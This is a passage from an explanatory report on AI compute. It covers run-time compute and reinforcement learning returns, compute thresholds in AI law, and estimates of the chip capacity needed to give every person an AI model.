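| Growth in compute per year | Effective compute if algorithms improve independently | Effective compute if algorithmic gains depend on scale |
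|---|---|---|
| 5x | 15x | 15x |
| 2x | 6x | 3.2x |
| None | 3x | None |

The two cases are hard to tell apart from past data because they look the same as long as compute grows 5x a year. The truth probably lies in between. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A slowdown in AI progress might also lag behind a slowdown in compute growth, by perhaps two to three years according to a guess in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025).

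### Can researchers replace experiments?

Compute also limits the search for better algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size, for example, was nearly as efficient as the later advice over the range they had tested, and fell behind only in larger runs. If most ideas have to be tested at large scale, a laboratory that doubled its research staff without adding compute would mainly end up with more untested ideas.

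The opposing view is that enough skilled labour, human or automated, could make up for scarce compute. Some important ideas take little compute to test. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was already about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP, an amount of compute that an H100 can supply in a few seconds at 40 percent utilisation. Later work also traced part of Kaplan and colleagues' error to flaws in their analysis, which more careful researchers might have caught without a larger run.

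Extra labour may help most by improving training data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow AI-driven research but not stop it from accelerating.

Recent progress doesn't settle how much algorithms contribute compared with compute. Models improved even though training runs didn't grow much, but OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025. Its researchers may have needed the extra experiments this paid for to find the improvements.

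The split between algorithms and compute matters most if AI systems take over the research. Economic models of that case depend on how much efficiency rises when total research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If efficiency more than doubles, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and thinks they contain two errors with opposite effects. Many use a figure of only 3x a year for algorithmic progress, which may make research look less productive than it is. They also count gains from scaling up training compute as the result of research, which makes it look more productive.

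Ho guesses that compute would be a strong bottleneck, but he gives about a 15 percent chance that automated research improves efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a single year.

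## Is training compute still a good measure when models also compute at the time of use?

Training compute is still a useful guide to which developers are at the frontier, but it has become a weaker guide to what any one model can do. Since late 2024, the leading models have used a large and variable amount of compute on each problem. A model may fail a task when it uses little compute and solve it when it uses a lot, with no change in its training compute.

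### Models that reason before they answer

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. On AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

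Run-time compute is the extra inference a model uses on one problem to get a better answer. The model can think for longer or make several separate attempts. OpenAI's o1 reached 83 percent on AIME with 64 attempts at each problem and a vote among the answers. It reached 93 percent with 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring program to choose between them, 19 points higher than with a single attempt.

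Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the good ones. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50, partly by running tests on them. It scored 213 points, while a random choice would have scored 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

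### What ten times the run-time compute buys

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect on more recent models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger token budgets than usual. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers to each problem.

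| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
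| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. Terminal-Bench gained 1.3 points, but its gain per tenfold increase is much larger because its budget grew by little more than a third. The gains are averages, and models differed widely. The spread around the FrontierMath gain is 11 points either way, and that test had only 12 problems. The two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones.

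These curves cannot fall, because a problem counts as solved once any submission is right, even if the model later submits a wrong answer. In half of the runs, the software also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A programmer can often supply such feedback by running tests, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't.

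On computer-security tasks, a larger token budget lets models complete much longer tasks. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which here is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14, or about 4.5 times for each tenfold increase in budget. This may be largely because long tasks take many steps. Across 289 software and security tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take.

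Returns from compute at the time of use diminish at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compares them with the simplest use of compute, which is to make independent attempts and keep the best. If one side makes ten times as many attempts as the other, the odds are ten to one that it has the best attempt. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, those odds correspond to a 400-point difference, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds 400 points. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but their gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then declined. Once that gain falls below 400 points, starting a new attempt is a better use of tokens than continuing.

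Longer thinking can even lower a score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion parameters did best on AIME with about 12,000 tokens per problem and got worse beyond that. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that five models' performance levelled off or fell when the software forced them to keep working until they reached a set budget. AISI's scoring would hide such declines because it credits the best submission.

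GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, also suggest that the number of tokens isn't enough to predict a score, even for a single model on a single test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The maximum-effort run cost less, $26,098 compared with $38,166, perhaps because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. With different software, which kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every level of effort. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar change for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored higher with fewer output tokens.

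### How much compute reinforcement learning adds

The first reasoning models needed little extra training compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), suggests that reinforcement learning added about 1 percent to the compute used in pre-training. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which would raise the increase to about 10 percent if Ord's estimate is right.

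By July 2025 reinforcement learning's share of training compute was much larger, at least at xAI. A chart in the launch video for Grok 4 suggested that xAI had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Measured in GPU-days, the share was even higher for Reflection's Beam. In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached an equal split but were probably close.

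Expanding reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it was a small part of that total. Going from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 10 percent raises the total by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in its compute raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much.

Most early research on reinforcement learning for language models tested small changes at small scale, and the results often conflicted. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves of performance against compute to compare how different methods behave as compute grows. A better method can make the curve climb faster or raise the level at which it flattens. A laboratory that judges methods only by how quickly they improve in short runs may therefore choose one that flattens at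 a low level.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord compares the two halves of OpenAI's chart for o1, each covering about a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more run-time compute, and from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that the second slope is half as steep, so developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in run-time compute. His rounded end points imply a factor nearer 4,300, but a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits the larger figure, with accuracy rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

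Ord attributes the poor returns from reinforcement learning to how little the model learns from each attempt. Pre-training corrects the model on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. By his estimate, this gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does.

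Ord estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Because reinforcement learning is now a large part of total training compute, the total would also have to grow about a millionfold. Even at 5x a year, that would take more than eight years.

Run-time compute would then be the main way to turn more computation into better results, and the developer or user has to pay for it every time the model is used. Ord finds that most of the improvement in the early reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

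Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), uses a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, to estimate what agents cost per hour of the human work they do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR appears to have estimated them from o1's. The general pattern of hourly costs rising on longer tasks is less doubtful. METR (2026) also draws agents' performance as levelling off sooner than people's as spending rises, and considers this accurate for most current tasks.

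### How long does the extra cost last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord published in February, accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

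Cheaper chips, smaller models, better serving software and shorter reasoning all contribute to such savings. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall "very roughly" 5x to 10x a year. At those rates, something ten times too expensive today would become affordable in 12 to 17 months. Epoch adds that the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the cheaper models.

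Epoch also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the compute numbers from its o1 chart, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can change the slope. In experiments at much smaller scale, a newer form of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common earlier method. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small share of the cost.

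*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that an agent may use more compute simply because it is doing a longer job, for which a person would also charge more. AISI found that token use rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, which supports this. Ord's hourly prices account for the length of the job and still rise, but they come from a handful of models with uncertain costs.

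Although their conclusions differ, Ord and Epoch both expect a delay between the first demonstration of an ability and its affordable use. Epoch's numbers imply a delay of one to three years for an ability that starts out ten to a hundred times too expensive. Ord's forecast of slower progress is harder to assess. In AISI's tests, newer models generally solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. On four of six benchmarks they also used fewer tokens on the problems they could solve, so recent progress didn't come only from longer thinking. But outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning went into these models, so they can't tell from these results whether the returns to reinforcement learning are as poor as Ord believes.

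### What the training total leaves out

Ord cites estimates by Andy Jones and by Epoch AI that a thousandfold increase in run-time compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in run-time compute is equivalent to a 4.6-fold increase in training compute, or about a year of growth at the frontier. The benefit varies by task, since the same tenfold increase adds almost 12 points on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench. A model's training compute therefore corresponds to a range of abilities, and what a user gets within that range depends on the task, the software and the money available.

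Distilling a large model into a small one creates a different problem. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The model scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME when trained directly by reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1. The examples added well under 1 percent to the small model's training compute. That total excludes the compute that went into R1, although the result depended on it.

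### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks the model could pose across the EU and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold.

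California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 1e26 operations and applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8e25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Grok 4, at an estimated 5e26, is above all of them.

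California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data). The EU Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. Neither threshold counts the compute used to run the finished model.

Counting reinforcement learning can put a model over a compute threshold. Beam's main run used about a third of the EU limit of 1e25 operations, and reinforcement learning then took more than twice as many GPU-days. If the GPUs did as much useful arithmetic per day in both stages, the total was slightly over the limit. The true figure may well be lower, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which tends to use chips less efficiently. The number of chips and weeks alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether the model passed the limit.

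Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work well. Small models often outperform larger ones, and methods such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use can add ability with little or no extra training. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

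In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination. Other evidence would then determine which safeguards each model needs. Compute suits this role because it correlates with capability and developers can estimate it before they train a model, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

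Hooker's objection has grown stronger since 2024. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that rules based on the model itself become less effective as more of the gains come from run-time compute, the software around a model and assets that only some users can add. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that took 1e25 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1e24 FLOP, well below the European limit.

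Even so, training compute can still serve as a first filter despite many of these problems. A distilled model normally exists only because someone trained a larger one first. The larger model probably passed the threshold and gave regulators a chance to learn what such models can do. This helps less when the smaller model's developer is in another country or removes the original safeguards. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

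A first filter also depends on the quality of the tests that follow it. One AISI test simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 2.5 million would have missed the ability.

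## How much compute would an AI assistant for every person need?

The Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate several pages of text a day for every person on Earth. Giving each person an assistant that generates text around the clock would take about 14 to 570 times as much capacity. Most of that range comes from differences in how much text the assistant has to keep in context as it works.

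### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a step called prefill. For each token, it stores some intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the token again. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a step called decoding, and reads the cache for every new token. Calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs, and memory bandwidth limits decoding.

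Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out both speeds for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The hardware is a rack of 72 GB200 chips, which can do 7.2e17 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and fetch 576 trillion bytes a second from memory. By the 2N rule, reading an 8,000-token prompt takes:

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ≈ 5.1e14 FLOP

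The rack can do that work in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1 millisecond including attention. Loading the model from memory adds little time at this stage, because the rack can load it once and use it for all 8,000 tokens.

When the model writes, the rack has to load the parameters again for every new token. At 4 bits each they fill 500 gigabytes:

500 billion bytes ÷ 576 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

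The arithmetic for one token takes a tiny fraction of that time, so a rack generating text for one person at a time would leave nearly all its computing power idle.

### Why providers serve people in batches

Providers avoid this waste by generating text for many users at once. The rack loads each parameter once per step and uses it for everyone in the batch. Only the time spent fetching each user's cache grows with the number of users. With 8,000-token prompts, generating 1,000 tokens for each of B users takes about 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

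While the rack waits for memory, its idle arithmetic units can read the prompts of the next batch. Reading and writing together need about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic, so a batch takes whichever of the two times is longer:

| Users in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Output of the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 109,000 tokens per second |
| 400 | 1.1 seconds | 375,000 tokens per second |
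| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 tokens per second |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 667,000 tokens per second |

Serving 870 users at once instead of 100 multiplies the total output by six and makes each user wait only 0.4 seconds longer. Beyond 870, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so a larger batch slows everyone down without raising the total output. The gain from adding users is smaller below 100, because a mixture-of-experts model serving only a few people can skip loading some of its experts.

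Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can triple the speed of writing for a given batch. It doesn't speed up reading, so the overall gain is closer to 1.6 to 2 times, and the gain disappears once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

Real racks are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The predictions fit best when Epoch assumed that chips reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimated output of a rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

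### What the Blackwells of 2025 could serve

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, enough for about 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 of the newer GB300s. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI compute. At 400,000 tokens a second each, the GB200 racks could generate 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion.

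That total assumes short prompts. Epoch repeats the calculation for prompts of 25,000 tokens, about the average for coding agents, and of 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions easily reach. Each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and every user gets at least 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed that people find acceptable. Dividing the capacity among 8.2 billion people gives:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Per person per day | Per person per month |
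|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 211,000 | 6.3 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 63,000 | 1.9 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 5,300 | 158,000 |

Epoch's own rounded range is 150,000 to 7 million tokens per person per month.

Prompts that are 16 times longer cut the output 40-fold, partly because attention makes the arithmetic for reading a prompt grow faster than the prompt's length. The cache also grows with the prompt. Kimi stores about 33 kilobytes per token, or more than 4 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt. With about 120 users with prompts this long in a batch, the rack spends as long fetching their caches as fetching the model.

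The long-prompt estimate is probably too low for real agents. Epoch assumes the model processes the whole prompt from scratch on every request, but an agent on its fiftieth step has normally processed most of its 128,000 tokens already. If the provider has kept the cache, the model only has to process the new tokens.

The calculation also leaves out the 60 percent of the world's AI compute that isn't Blackwell, and it assumes that every Blackwell chip is running and serving users. Counting all the world's AI chips would raise capacity to up to 2.5 times Epoch's figure. But only 60 to 80 percent of them were running, and OpenAI uses about half of its compute for research and training. If other owners did the same, the capacity left for users would be 0.75 to 1 times Epoch's figure. The Blackwell estimate is therefore a reasonable approximation of the world's capacity to serve a model like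 Kimi at the end of 2025.

### Four levels of service

The amount of text each person receives can be turned into a demand on the world's chips. At 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, the sum is:

8.2 billion people × 10,000 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.95 billion tokens per second

That is 5 percent of the Blackwells' capacity with short prompts and 1.9 times their capacity with long ones. Larger amounts follow in the same way:

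| Output for every person | Tokens per second, worldwide | Share of capacity, short prompts | Medium prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens a day | 0.95 billion | 5% | 16% | 1.9x |
| 1 million tokens a day | 95 billion | 4.7x | 16x | 190x |
| 35 tokens a second, all day | 287 billion | 14x | 48x | 574x |

An output of 10,000 tokens a day suits a chatbot that answers questions. One million a day is roughly what each Meta employee received from AI. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day, most of them input. If their AI agents read 25 tokens for each one they wrote, as Epoch assumes, each employee received about 900,000 output tokens a day. An assistant that never stopped writing, at a constant 35 tokens a second, would produce 3 million a day.

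The 190x figure for long prompts overstates the compute needed to give everyone a Meta employee's level of use. Generating a million output tokens a day with 128,000-token prompts means making a thousand requests and reading 128 million tokens, about five times a Meta employee's daily total of 24 million, input and output combined. If everyone on Earth used 24 million tokens a day, they would need about 12 times the Blackwells' capacity with short prompts, 14 times with medium ones and 35 times with long ones. This range is much narrower because the total is fixed, so longer prompts leave fewer tokens for the answers.

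At the most demanding level, each person has a whole chip. Providing one H100e for each of 8.2 billion people would take about 410 times the 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### Brockman's 10 billion GPUs

The idea of a chip for everyone comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He told CNBC in September 2025 that AI would keep working while its users slept and that the world would need about 10 billion GPUs. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* takes its title from his explanation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future* also quotes him as saying that the industry was "three orders of magnitude off". He was about right, since 10 billion is about 625 times the roughly 16 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of that September.

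Electricity shows how large the number is. Epoch AI's power figures work out at 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2.1 for each GB200, including servers and networking. With a value in between:

10 billion chips × 1.7 kilowatts = 17 terawatts

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and Brockman's chips would need nearly five times that. If he meant enough GB200s to match 10 billion H100s, they would draw about 8 terawatts, still more than twice the world's output.

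TechRadar put the requirement at petawatt scale, which is far too high. A petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, so each of the 10 billion chips would have to draw 100 kilowatts, which is closer to the power of a full rack. OpenAI (2025) announced that the 10 gigawatts of data centres in the deal Brockman was promoting would hold "millions of GPUs". This is consistent with 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, which gives 5.9 million. Reaching 10 billion would take 1,700 such deals.

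A dedicated chip would also be a poor way to give someone an assistant. A GB200 has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold Kimi's 500 gigabytes of parameters. In a shared rack, the average Blackwell chip can generate 35 tokens a second for about 170 people if their prompts are short, or for about four if they're long. Each person with an always-on assistant would therefore need somewhere from less than a hundredth of a chip to a quarter of one, unless they wanted several agents at once or a much larger model.

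Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested sharing out tokens instead of chips. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes his idea that everybody on Earth should get one trillion tokens as a kind of "universal basic wealth". The Blackwell chips of 2025 would need 13,000 years to generate everybody's tokens as output from a model like Kimi with short prompts.

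### How many years of growth?

If capacity multiplies by g every year, reaching m times today's level takes ln m ÷ ln g years. One possible value of g is about 2.5, because the rated speed of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5x a year and growth of the stock should slow towards that rate. Another is 3.4, which Epoch's model of inference gives for an AI model of fixed size. Epoch's model has arithmetic capacity growing 3.4x a year and memory bandwidth 4.1x, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run.

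| Level of service for everyone | Multiple of end-2025 level | Years at 2.5x | Years at 3.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens a day, short prompts | 0.05x | already possible | already possible |
| 10,000 tokens a day, long prompts | 1.9x | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 million tokens a day, short prompts | 4.7x | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 million tokens a day, long prompts | 190x | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Constant 35 tokens a second, short prompts | 14x | 2.9 | 2.2 |
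| Constant 35 tokens a second, long prompts | 574x | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| One H100e each | 410x | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Brockman's 10 billion GPUs, as H100e | 500x | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Counting from the end of 2025, an always-on assistant for everyone would become possible in early 2028 with short prompts and fast growth, or in late 2032 with long prompts and slow growth. The slower rate is the better guide for the last two rows, because they are based on rated speed rather than the output of a particular model. All the dates assume uninterrupted growth, which is a strong assumption for increases of several hundredfold.

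Because compute grows exponentially, errors in the estimated requirement affect the dates less than the multiples. If the true requirement is twice as large, the date is about seven months later with growth of 3.4x a year and nine months later with 2.5x. If it is ten times as large, the date is about two years later with 3.4x and two and a half years later with 2.5x.

### Busy hours, bigger models and better software

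These calculations spread each person's use evenly over the day. If the load in the busiest hour is twice the average, a provider needs twice as many chips or has to make people wait. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at busy times and rewarded them for working at other times. Users in different time zones even out some of the peaks, and an assistant that works in the background can do much of its work at night.

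A larger model would raise the requirement further. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K2.6 scores 152, close to GPT-5 but 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi, and OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost while half of OpenAI's price is profit. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve, and every line of the table would need roughly another year of growth in compute.

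Even at Moonshot's price, writing 10,000 tokens a day for everyone in the world would cost about $120 billion a year, or $15 per person. A million tokens a day would cost $12 trillion a year, or $1,460 per person. These figures exclude the charge for reading prompts, which can be substantial for agents. Most people couldn't pay $1,460 a year for an assistant, so they would get that much service only if prices fell a lot or someone else paid.

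According to The AI Corner, Altman says the price of a given AI ability has been falling about 10x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range of 5x to 10x. Some of this comes from cheaper chips, which the growth in capacity already includes. Dividing by 1.5 to remove the effect of the chips leaves 3.3x to 6.7x a year from better models and software.

If that continued while hardware capacity grew 3.4x a year, the world's capacity to serve a model as capable as Kimi is now would grow 11x to 23x a year. Everyone could then have a constant stream with long prompts in two to three years instead of five. But the assistant would be no more capable than a good open model from spring 2026, and by then many people would probably want something better.

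### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Token use has been growing much faster than 3.4x a year. Epoch notes that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about 10x a year, as has the worldwide total estimated by the research group Exponential View. If demand for a given model grows 10x a year and the capacity to serve it grows 3.4x, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9x a year.

Some demand is growing more slowly. Google (2025) reported that customers' direct use of its models through its programming interface reached 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was about 32 billion, according to ENTER.CO's *Resultados de Alphabet* (2026). That is growth of 4.6x, only a little faster than Epoch's estimate for supply. Google's total includes search summaries, which may have grown faster because Google added them for people who hadn't asked for them.

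The heaviest users have increased their use most. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman says that someone at OpenAI uses 100 billion tokens a month, a million times as many as the company's top user did more than six years earlier. If this person's agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, they write about 1,500 tokens a second, as much as 42 always-on assistants. The American Bazaar quotes Altman as saying that the earlier record of 100,000 tokens a month is now "about the per capita average in the world".

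Exponential View's total of about 5 billion tokens a second, or 1.6 million per person per month, provides a check on Altman's average. The two agree reasonably well if Altman counted only output tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, Exponential View's total includes about 180,000 output tokens per person per month.

Whether capacity looks scarce also depends on whether input tokens are counted. Epoch compares the 5 billion tokens a second with the output tokens the chips could generate, and finds enough capacity for short and medium prompts but not for long ones. But the 5 billion probably includes input. If so, the comparison should use the Blackwells' capacity for input and output together, which is about 180 billion tokens a second with short prompts (160 billion input and 20 billion output) and about 65 billion with long ones. The world's traffic was then only 3 to 8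 percent of what the chips could process with a model of Kimi's size. If demand grew 10x a year and supply 3.4x, demand would catch up with supply in two to three years.

Epoch's case that demand may already exceed supply relies more on software engineers, the most intensive users. The world has about 30 million of them, and in a 2025 survey 47 percent of developers used AI every day. At the bottom of Epoch's range, each daily user needs as many tokens as a Meta employee. At the top, each spends the $300 a day that some Apple engineers reportedly may, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. The totals are:

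30 million × 0.47 × 1 million ≈ 14 trillion tokens a day, or 0.16 billion a second

30 million × 0.47 × 25 million ≈ 350 trillion tokens a day, or 4 billion a second

The upper figure is eight times the Blackwells' capacity with long prompts. It is an extreme case, because $300 is a limit, not an average, and most of the world's employers couldn't afford it.

Companies nevertheless report a shortage. At a conference in June 2026, Brockman said there would never be enough compute to satisfy demand. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports his estimate that only 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion who used ChatGPT. Those agent users may already strain the supply, and giving everyone in the world the same service would take about 400 to 800 times as many chips as they use. Brockman has an interest in justifying OpenAI's spending, but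 his user numbers suggest a similar compute requirement to the long-prompt estimates.

Compute can be scarce even when the token count is low. Some chips are used for research and others are still waiting to be installed, which leaves fewer for users, and the laboratories' best models probably cost several times more to run than Kimi. A fleet large enough for the busiest hour is also partly idle at night. A customer who needs a large block of chips in one place may find none even when many are idle elsewhere.

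Chip rental prices rose with the shortage for most of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although ageing chips normally get cheaper.

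Then, in November, supply suddenly exceeded demand, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also from The Information, cites brokers who say some start-ups had rented more than they needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip-hour. He adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad could free more capacity for American laboratories.

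A 29 percent cut is large for a few weeks, but if B200 rents elsewhere fell by the same proportion from their autumn level, they would still be more than 50 percent higher than in January. The reversal looks more like a temporary surplus than proof that there was never a shortage. But it shows that token demand growing 10x a year doesn't guarantee buyers for every new chip, whatever the price.

Customers also respond to cost. Altman said in June that companies had never complained about the price of AI before and that it was "all of a sudden a huge issue". Axios mentions one company that accidentally ran up a $500 million bill in a month. Epoch expects that in a shortage the largest models would become more expensive and most people would switch to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said at the same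 conference as Brockman that companies will use the most expensive models to manage and review work and cheaper ones to do most of it.

### Assistants counted as workers

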